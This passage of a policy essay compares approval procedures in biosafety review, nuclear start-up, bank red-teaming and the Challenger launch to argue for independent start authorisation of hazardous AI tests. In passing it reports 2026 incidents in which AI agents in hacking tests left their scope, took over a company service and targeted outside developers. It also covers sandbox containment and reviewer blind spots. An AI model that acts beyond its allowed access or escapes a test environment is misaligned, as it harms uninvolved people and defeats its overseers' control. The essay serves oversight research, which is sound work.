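With these figures, the outside check is worthwhile as long as the developer's own check still finds more than half of the faults. A veto can protect against a decline in the developer's check if it lets the outsider block a start but not accept the residual risk for the company. The company's own risk owner would still have to sign first and answer for the result. A reviewer who finds an obvious fault should record it as a failure of the company's check.

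These objections are strong against giving outsiders a general power over research, but much weaker against a narrow power to refuse a hacking test until someone has shown that its network is closed and that people can stop it. Finding a reviewer who is free to refuse is the harder problem. Evaluators now work at the developers' invitation. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access, and both companies choose who assesses them. A reviewer who blocks an important test may not be invited back, so a veto that the company can withdraw would be weak when the pressure to start was greatest.

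Two California bills that had passed the legislature by September could make reviewers more independent. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. As Lehane describes them, neither bill would let an assessor or auditor block a test from starting.

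## Committee approval of a laboratory trial of AI help in biology

In the United States, many biology experiments cannot begin until a committee, including at least one person from outside the institution, has approved them. AI evaluators do not work under this kind of veto, but at least one large AI evaluation went through such committees because it took place in a laboratory with living cells and paid volunteers. That evaluation, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI models help novices with the laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

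### What the novices did

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Each could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-six participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

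The main measure was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

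The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. Its planners had expected completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, or about 14 and 31 people. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial's results as an estimate of the worst case.

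### How the organisms and tasks limited the danger

The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the laboratory work itself had to be safe. Hong and colleagues chose tasks that were "chemically and biologically discontinuous", meaning that the tasks' materials did not together make a dangerous organism. The human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and the RNA was unrelated to the virus.

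The virus was adeno-associated virus, which does not cause disease. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, explains in its post *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that this virus cannot replicate on its own and is generally easier to build than influenza. All participants completed safety training before they started.

These choices made the trial less realistic. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, so even those who completed the core tasks had not shown that they could make a dangerous virus. A sealed network similarly makes a hacking test less realistic. But an approver could judge how bad a biological accident could be from the list of organisms, without knowing how capable the models were.

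### The approvals, and who could stop the trial

Hong and colleagues report that Advarra, a company that provides ethics review, approved the protocol and every amendment. They mention a biosafety committee only in their acknowledgements, where they thank two of its members. Active Site says this committee also approved the protocol and amendments. Neither account gives the committee's reasons, its full membership, or any conditions it set.

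Federal rules may not have required either approval. They apply mainly to research that the government conducts or supports and to institutions that receive federal money, and the trial's listed funders were all private. Local law may have required some review. Active Site had two separate bodies review the work. Outsiders know more about who approved this trial than about who approved any of the hacking tests of 2026.

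An advisory board of outside experts also commented on the design and assessed the ethical risks of publishing. Two funders each had a representative on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the tested models. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run, but they were represented on this board, which also authorised publication.

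The paper does not say who could stop the trial. Active Site says that trained safety officers watched the participants continuously, but not whether they could halt a session. Participants could leave without losing pay for the time they had spent. Where the federal rules apply, an ethics board can suspend its approval if researchers ignore its requirements or a participant suffers unexpected serious harm. Suspension is useful when a study is badly run, but it takes too long to help during a spill.

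The models also changed during the trial, because the protocol allowed any model from the three developers. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Hong and colleagues do not say whether either committee considered the new models separately. Broad approval was reasonable for this trial because a new chatbot made little difference to the biological hazard. In a hacking test, the same kind of approval would let a developer substitute a much more dangerous model without further review.

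### What each committee must establish

An institutional review board protects the people who take part in research. An institutional biosafety committee reviews the biological work under rules set by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research.

| | Institutional review board | Institutional biosafety committee |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Research participants | Laboratory workers, the public and the environment |
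| Who sits on it | At least five people of varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution | At least five people with the relevant expertise between them, including two outsiders who represent the local community |
| What it examines | Risks, benefits, consent, selection of participants and privacy | Containment, facilities, procedures and staff training |
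| Members with a conflict of interest | May only provide information | May only provide information |

To approve a trial, the review board must find that it meets all the federal criteria, which Cal State East Bay's *Criteria for Approval or Suspension of Research* reproduces. Researchers must minimise the risks by using a sound design, and the remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge expected. They must also select participants fairly, obtain and document informed consent, and protect privacy. Where appropriate, they must monitor the data for signs of harm.

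The board weighs risk against expected knowledge, so it can refuse a trial for poor design. Active Site presumably included its forecast of completion rates in its case for approval, and the forecast proved far too optimistic. As far as the published accounts show, the mistake harmed no participants, but the trial produced less knowledge than its planners had expected.

The biosafety committee decides whether the proposed containment suits the organisms and whether the staff and facilities are adequate. The permission required depends on the experiment. A small class of experiments needs approval from both the NIH director and the local committee before they begin. For some lower-risk work, researchers only have to notify the committee when they start (NIH, *IBC Frequently Asked Questions*, 2009), and other work is exempt.

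Virginia Tech's *Policy Addressing Conflict of Interest* bars biosafety committee members from reviewing a project if they have worked on it, expect to work on it or have a direct financial interest in it. At the University of Wisconsin-La Crosse, two chemists presented their own teaching protocol to the biosafety committee and then recused themselves.

A review board isn't fully independent, since most of its members can work for an institution that benefits from the research. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) partly makes up for this by barring the institution's officials from approving research that the board has rejected, though they may reject research it has approved. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, can overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

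### How a committee holds up the work

Stanford's *November 2025 Panel 2 Minutes* (2025) show how biosafety approval works in practice. All nine members present voted to approve one protocol on the condition that the researchers state whether they would remove a catheter after using it. No work could begin until they had answered. The committee also took up another protocol that it had set aside the month before.

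The question about the catheter was a small one, but one missing fact was enough to prevent the start, even if nobody suspected serious danger. In the tests at Irregular, the missing fact was whether the machines had internet access, and nobody had to supply it.

The minutes also let outsiders see the vote and its conditions. NIH requires institutions to publish minutes of biosafety committee meetings held from June 2025, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). The committee for the AI trial probably made its original decision before then, since the sessions began on 26 June, and the requirement may not have applied to a privately funded study.

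### Whether the work would help an attacker

Neither committee is responsible for assessing whether a study's findings would help someone cause harm. Under the federal criteria, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained among the risks of the research. This rule keeps a board from blocking a study because its members dislike the policies that might follow. It also means a board could approve an experiment that was safe to run but produced a guide to making a weapon.

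Biosafety committees have a broad duty to identify risks to public health and the environment, but their rules focus on the organisms in the laboratory and how they might escape. The rules largely don't cover what a reader might do with the published results.

The trial raised this problem in two ways. Its results show which steps novices fail at and where AI helps, and the advisory board considered the risks of publishing them. The trial also gave 153 people up to eight weeks of practice, about half of them with unfiltered models. The eligibility criteria covered age, availability, English and experience, but not what participants intended to do with the skills. The danger was probably small, because only nine people completed the core tasks, but nobody could have known that when the trial began.

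The American government deals with misuse through other rules. A July 2026 policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers work that could make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* reports that institutions must check all their life sciences research against the policy. An independent outside body reviews projects that may fall under the ban before they can receive funding.

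This policy came after the trial and would probably not have covered it, because nobody was trying to make a virus more dangerous. It also excludes most research done only on computers. According to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the policy covers such work if it results in a dangerous agent or involves a foreign entity of concern. A test in which researchers ask an AI model to plan a more dangerous virus, but nobody makes it, could therefore fall outside all three kinds of review.

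### Whether the model might act out of scope

The criteria for both committees also leave out the AI model's behaviour, including whether it respects limits, as well as what it can connect to and who can switch it off. Hong and colleagues describe no assessment of these things.

The omission mattered little in 2025, because the models gave advice and people did the physical work. A reckless suggestion had no physical effect unless a participant carried it out, in a room with safety officers and harmless organisms. Hong and colleagues note that future models may work with tools that automate laboratory procedures. A model that could operate a robot or order DNA would itself be a hazard, and the list of organisms in the room would no longer be enough to judge the worst possible outcome.

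A biosafety committee might well ask about the robot, but its members may not know how to evaluate a sandbox. Federal rules partly address this problem for review boards by letting them invite specialists to help with matters beyond their expertise. The specialists do not vote, so the board would still have to understand their advice well enough to act on it.

Ethics review also starts from the people researchers plan to study. In a Los Alamos National Laboratory study with OpenAI, people used *E. coli* to make and purify insulin. The laboratory's human-subjects board approved the work, and every participant consented. Nobody had planned to involve the software developers whom AISI's agents targeted, so a board reading AISI's proposal would have found no participants to protect.

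### Delay and uneven quality

Researchers have long complained that review boards are slow and that different boards reach different decisions. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) measured both problems in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*. They sought approval for one low-risk study at 43 clinics for American veterans. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky.

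Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Most requested changes were to the wording of consent forms, and two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants. The AI trial lasted 58 days, and two new models were added during it. A 286-day wait would have been almost five times as long as the trial, and the trial's results would have described models that their developers had already replaced.

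The evidence is old, and since 2020 most federally supported studies with several American sites have had to use a single review board. This prevents contradictory decisions and removes much of the repeated paperwork, but it does not improve the quality of the board's decision.

NIH is trying to reduce the burden on biosafety committees too. Its draft policy of August 2026 would reduce administrative requirements for low-risk work and strengthen the committees, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). It would also extend the rules beyond genetically modified material to natural pathogens and toxins, according to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026). NIH planned to publish the final version in autumn 2026. The draft still covers only biological hazards in laboratories, so it would not bring an AI model's own actions under review.

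A fast review is of little value if the reviewer misses an obvious danger. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, created a fictitious medical device company and a fictitious surgical gel. It sent a plan for testing the gel on people to three commercial review boards. Two rejected the plan, and the third approved it.

Three boards are far too few to establish an error rate, but they show why it matters who chooses the reviewer. Suppose that each board has a one in three chance of approving a bad plan, and that the boards judge independently. A sponsor who can try three of them will find one that approves about 70% of the time:

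1 − (2/3)^3 ≈ 0.70

If outside evaluators gained the power to refuse an AI test, a developer could likewise take a rejected plan to a more lenient evaluator. Requiring developers to disclose every earlier refusal and the reasons for it would make this much harder and add almost no delay.

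## Permission to start in nuclear plants and bank security tests

A biosafety committee mostly judges a plan. Before a contractor may start the most hazardous nuclear work for the US Department of Energy, a team usually also has to inspect the finished facility. When a bank lets testers attack its live computer systems under the main European framework, an official from a public authority must first approve the attack plan. Both procedures control whether a dangerous activity may start, as an approval procedure for AI evaluations would.

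### Who may start a nuclear facility

Contractors run most of the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities, which include reactors and plants that handle material for weapons. The department's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), an order dated 5 August, sets the current rules for starting and restarting facilities in the two most hazardous of three categories. Its predecessors, *Verification of Readiness to Start Up or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2010) and *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), also covered the third.

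The contractor normally gives 90 days' notice and submits a plan for a readiness review. The plan sets the boundaries of the review, lists the equipment and safety programmes it covers, and proposes interviews, demonstrations and drills. It must address core requirements, from fire protection to staff training, and the contractor must justify in writing any that it leaves out. The review can't begin until the contractor has met measurable conditions, such as showing through tests that the equipment works, or has put approved temporary measures in place.

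A review by the department normally takes three weeks: one to read documents, one on site and one to write the report. Each member of the team has to agree to the report, but a member who holds a different view can add a minority opinion. The report must conclude whether the start can proceed safely. A named official then decides. For facilities on the department's sites, that official depends on what is starting:

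| What is starting | Who may authorise it | Whose team reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor, for the first time | The Secretary of Energy or a delegate | The department's |
| A new facility other than a reactor | The department official who approves its safety documents, or a delegate | The department's |
| Work that a department official stopped for safety reasons | The same official or a delegate | The department's |
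| Work that has been shut down for more than 24 months | A senior official of the contractor | The contractor's |
| Work after a major modification | A senior official of the contractor | The contractor's |

This official is a line manager in the chain of command responsible for the work, so they are not independent of it. The role is closer to that of the risk owner, and any independence has to come from the review team.

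The rule on safety shutdowns is useful because a contractor cannot end a halt that the department ordered. But if the contractor stopped the work itself and no other rule applies, its own senior official may authorise the restart. Routine work, such as maintenance under existing procedures, needs no review after a short interruption. That exception would hardly have covered OpenAI's restart on 7 July, since agents taking control of a company service is not routine work.

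### Reviewers and findings

Reviewers on a contractor's team must not assess work they are directly responsible for. The leader of a department team must follow the same rule, but the other members only have to follow it as far as possible. A contractor's reviewer can follow the rule and still work for a company that wants the facility running on time, so the rule meets only half of the definition of independence used for AI tests.

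In an earlier version of the order, the Department of Energy wrote that managers should not use a review to prepare, because the review was meant to confirm independently that they were ready. Managers who expect reviewers to find faults have less reason to look for faults themselves.

The reviewers sort their findings into two groups. A pre-start finding is a fault that would make it unsafe to begin the work, so nobody may authorise the start until the contractor has corrected it. A post-start finding is a longer-term weakness that can be corrected after the start, but only if there is an approved plan for doing so. In a hacking test, an open internet connection would clearly be a pre-start finding, while untidy record-keeping might be a post-start one.

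Sorting findings this way keeps small faults from delaying a start indefinitely and leaves a record of what someone chose to accept. However, people under pressure may move an awkward finding into the second group. The Department of Energy's standard *Planning and Conducting Readiness Reviews* (2010) gives criteria for sorting findings, but the 2026 order does not make it mandatory.

### When a second reviewer helps

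Some starts used to go through two reviews. For facilities under the Department of Energy's Office of Science, *Procedure 7. Evaluating and Conducting Readiness Assessments (RAs)* describes a review led by the contractor, typically followed by one led by the department. Under the 2026 order, only one of the two is done. If the contractor leads it, a department official must still approve the plan, but the order does not require the department to repeat the inspection.

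How much protection this removes depends on whether the two teams would have missed the same faults. Suppose that each reviewer misses 20% of serious faults, and that one reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the other's. Together they miss:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses have a common cause. Both may have read the same inaccurate diagram of the network, for example. Out of every 100 faults, 10 are then invisible to both reviewers. Each misses about another 10 for reasons of their own, and roughly one of those is the same fault:

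0.10 + (0.10 × 0.10) = 0.11, or 11%

The second reviewer still helps, since 11% is better than 20%, but the pair misses nearly three times as many faults as two independent reviewers would. Adding more people with the same blind spot achieves almost nothing:

| Number of reviewers | Faults all of them miss if they are independent | Faults all of them miss if half of each one's misses share a cause |
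|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.01% |

A less skilled reviewer can therefore be the better choice. If an outsider misses 40% of faults, but for reasons unrelated to the first expert's, the two together miss 8%. The outsider could miss up to 55% and still do as well as a second expert who shares half of the first expert's misses.

Working for a different employer does not guarantee this kind of independence, since Anthropic and Irregular shared a false belief about their network. The second reviewer should also use a different method. If one person reads the firewall's settings, the other can test the connection, because an error in the settings file may mislead only the first reviewer.

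### Permission to attack a live bank

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out the main European procedure for testing banks' security by attacking them. TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming, and a red team is a group that plays the attacker. The European Central Bank (2025) first published the framework in May 2018 and updated it in January 2025. Authorities adopt it voluntarily, but the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law, makes such tests compulsory for many important financial firms. Major banks must run one at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed legal rules, which follow the same method.

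These tests are dangerous because they use the bank's real systems, so testers might crash a payment service or expose customers' data. Inside the bank, only a small control team may know about the test, since it is meant to show how the rest of the staff respond to a real attack. The team's members have access to the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, so they can stop a colleague from calling the police about a simulated attack.

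The authority appoints a test manager, who follows the test throughout but does not run it. An outside firm studies who might attack the bank and how, and the red team turns its findings into a plan. The red team usually comes from outside too, and DORA requires this for the largest banks. Several approvals come before the first attack:

| Step | Usual time | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Scope document | Up to six months from the authority's notice | The bank's management body and the authority |
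| Report on likely attackers | Four to six weeks | The test manager |
| Attack plan | Two to three weeks | The control team and the test manager |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | The control team and the test manager, for any change to the plan |

The scope document lists the bank's critical functions, the systems that support them and the targets the red team will try to reach. If the bank leaves out a critical function, it has to explain why. The attack plan describes at least three attacks step by step. It also lists the techniques the red team may and may not use and the measures for controlling risk. The testers' contracts should forbid them to extend the test to systems outside the scope without authorisation, or to threaten or bribe employees.

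The test manager is closer to an independent approver than anyone in the published accounts of the 2026 AI tests. This official must approve the attack before it can begin, and neither runs the test nor gains from its starting on time. The European Central Bank encourages authorities to choose someone who does not supervise the same bank, which should make the bank's staff more candid. The control team's approval adds a second check by people who know the systems well but work for the bank.

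### Who can suspend the attack

The control team may halt the test at any time, temporarily or permanently, if it fears damage to a system. The framework gives the test manager no equivalent power. The test manager can refuse to recognise the test if the bank breaks the rules or compromises safety, but the bank may then continue the attack for its own purposes. Losing recognition is still a serious penalty when the test is compulsory, because the bank would presumably have to repeat it.

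This division of power makes sense for a bank. The control team can see the damage first, and the bank would suffer much of the harm from a crash, so it has a strong reason to stop the test in time. Guidance from the European Central Bank (2025) makes the control team responsible for keeping any disruption within the bank's risk appetite, the amount of risk its leaders are willing to accept. The same division would work less well for an AI test on the live internet, where the people at risk may be strangers with no say in whether the test continues.

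If the red team gets stuck, as the AI models did in several of the 2026 incidents, the framework also lets the control team give it a "leg-up", such as a password or access to an internal network. The testers can then move on to the next stage without having to look for a way in through somebody else's systems. The attack plan lists the leg-ups they may need and sets deadlines for providing them, and the control team and the test manager must both approve each one.

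An AI evaluation could easily copy this. If a model has made no progress after a set number of steps, the test software could give it the missing password and record the help. The score for that stage would no longer measure what the model can do unaided, but the testers would still learn about the later stages, and the model would have less reason to leave the scope.

After the attack, the testers must remove any hidden access and malicious software they left. The framework also recommends "scope and date kill switches", which presumably disable the attack tools if they reach the wrong system or run past the agreed date. A similar clean-up would make sense after each AI run, because AISI's agents reused what earlier agents had left behind.

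### The Challenger launch

Formal approval can fail even when everyone follows the procedure. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that NASA had completed every step of its readiness review.

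That review had four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and project managers at NASA's centres checked the certificates. The programme manager then reviewed the shuttle as a whole, and a senior NASA official chaired a final meeting about two weeks before the launch.

NASA had known since December 1982 that the seals had no backup and that a failed seal could destroy the shuttle. When a seal was found damaged after a flight in 1985, the manager of the booster project, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a constraint on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the problem, but the Rogers Commission found that the officials at the top two levels did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The review papers for Challenger were several inches thick and did not mention the seals.

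The four levels therefore gave much less protection than they appeared to. Each relied on what the level below had reported, so an omission near the bottom could pass all the way to the top. Reviewers who share a blind spot have the same problem. NASA also had other ways of reporting trouble with the seals, including a group of engineers testing them, but that group did not report to the programme manager.

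The waivers were a separate weakness, because the person who imposed the limit could also lift it. Under the Department of Energy's 2026 order, a contractor that wants an exemption from the review rules needs approval from a safety official and the agreement of a central technical authority, so at least two more people would have to know about it.

Six safe flights after six waivers may also have made the next waiver easier to grant. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and the boosters' maker, Morton Thiokol, failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it and finally accepted it as a risk of flying. AISI likewise continued to accept live internet access after its reasons for doing so no longer applied.

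### Asked to prove that launch was unsafe

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned time. This alarmed Thiokol's engineers because it was far below the temperatures for which they had data. At 5:45 pm, the company told NASA managers by telephone that it thought the launch should be delayed. One manager, Judson Lovingood, understood this as advice to wait. His colleague Stanley Reinartz heard only questions that needed an answer and decided not to inform the programme manager.

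Thiokol then recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). After a second call with NASA and a private discussion, its managers reversed the recommendation, although its engineers still objected. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, whereas a normal readiness review required proof that it was safe.

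Nobody could have proved either case that night. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had come back, but at 95% confidence this rules out only a loss rate above about 12%:

1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

None of those flights had launched in such cold, so even this weak reassurance did not really apply. When the evidence is this thin, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose. The engineers' doubts would have been enough to delay the launch if NASA had required proof that the seals would hold, but the engineers had to show that the seals would fail.

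NASA was also trying to reach 24 flights a year, so every delay hurt, but waiting for warmer weather would have done far less harm than losing a crew. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. They did not know about Thiokol's written recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition, and they had not clearly understood a warning from another contractor, Rockwell, about ice on the launch pad.

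A minority opinion of the kind the Department of Energy now allows would have put the engineers' objection in front of the person making the decision, but it would not have settled who had the burden of proof. OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts that burden on whoever wants to continue a test that is already running. A start authorisation needs a similar rule for whoever wants to begin one. A lack of evidence that the sandbox leaks should not count as evidence that it is secure when nobody has tried to get out of it.

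### Where the comparison with AI tests breaks down

An AI developer runs far more tests than a nuclear site has starts. A bank may face a TIBER test once in three years, whereas Anthropic's first search for incidents covered 141,006 runs. One team doing three-week reviews without a break could complete about 17 a year. A developer that began one hazardous session every weekday would need 15 such teams:

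260 sessions ÷ 17.3 reviews per team ≈ 15

Reusing approved environments would avoid most of this, much as nuclear operators resume routine work under written procedures. But running an environment many times exposes rare faults that a week of inspection would probably miss.

AI systems also change too quickly for the nuclear timetable. Ninety days' notice and a three-week review add up to 111 days, nearly twice the length of the biology trial, and two new models became available during that trial. A major modification to a nuclear facility normally involves new equipment or a new process that an inspector can see, but a developer can replace one model with another without changing the rest of the test.

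The European Commission wants authorities to validate only the documents and decisions that directly affect a bank's security test, so that the work does not become an excessive burden. Under a similar rule for AI evaluations, the reviewer would need to see a change of model but would not need to approve a change in how the developer scores the results.

The testers who attack a bank are also easier to control than a model. They have signed contracts, need references from earlier clients, and can lose their livelihood or face prosecution if they attack the wrong company, so they have reason to obey a written list of forbidden techniques. A model may follow the same list, but no contract can deter it, so an approver has to rely much more on physical and technical barriers.

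AI evaluations have no settled standard for containment, and this is probably the hardest difference to overcome. In a nuclear review, a finding means that a facility has failed to meet a stated requirement in a way serious enough to affect safety. Reviewers can check the facility against detailed rules on fire, radiation and staff training. Engineers must also show that radioactive material will not start an uncontrolled chain reaction, either in normal use or after a credible accident. Physicists can calculate whether it would if they know the amount of material and its arrangement.

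Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a capable model in a sandbox. Anthropic's conditions and the American agencies' voluntary guidance include useful precautions, but neither sets an agreed limit on how often a sandbox may fail. A reviewer could record an open connection as a breach of a rule against internet access. But if the network is closed and the model has had only one day to look for a way out, one reviewer might call the sandbox ready and another might ask for a month, and neither could cite a stated requirement for how long the search should last.
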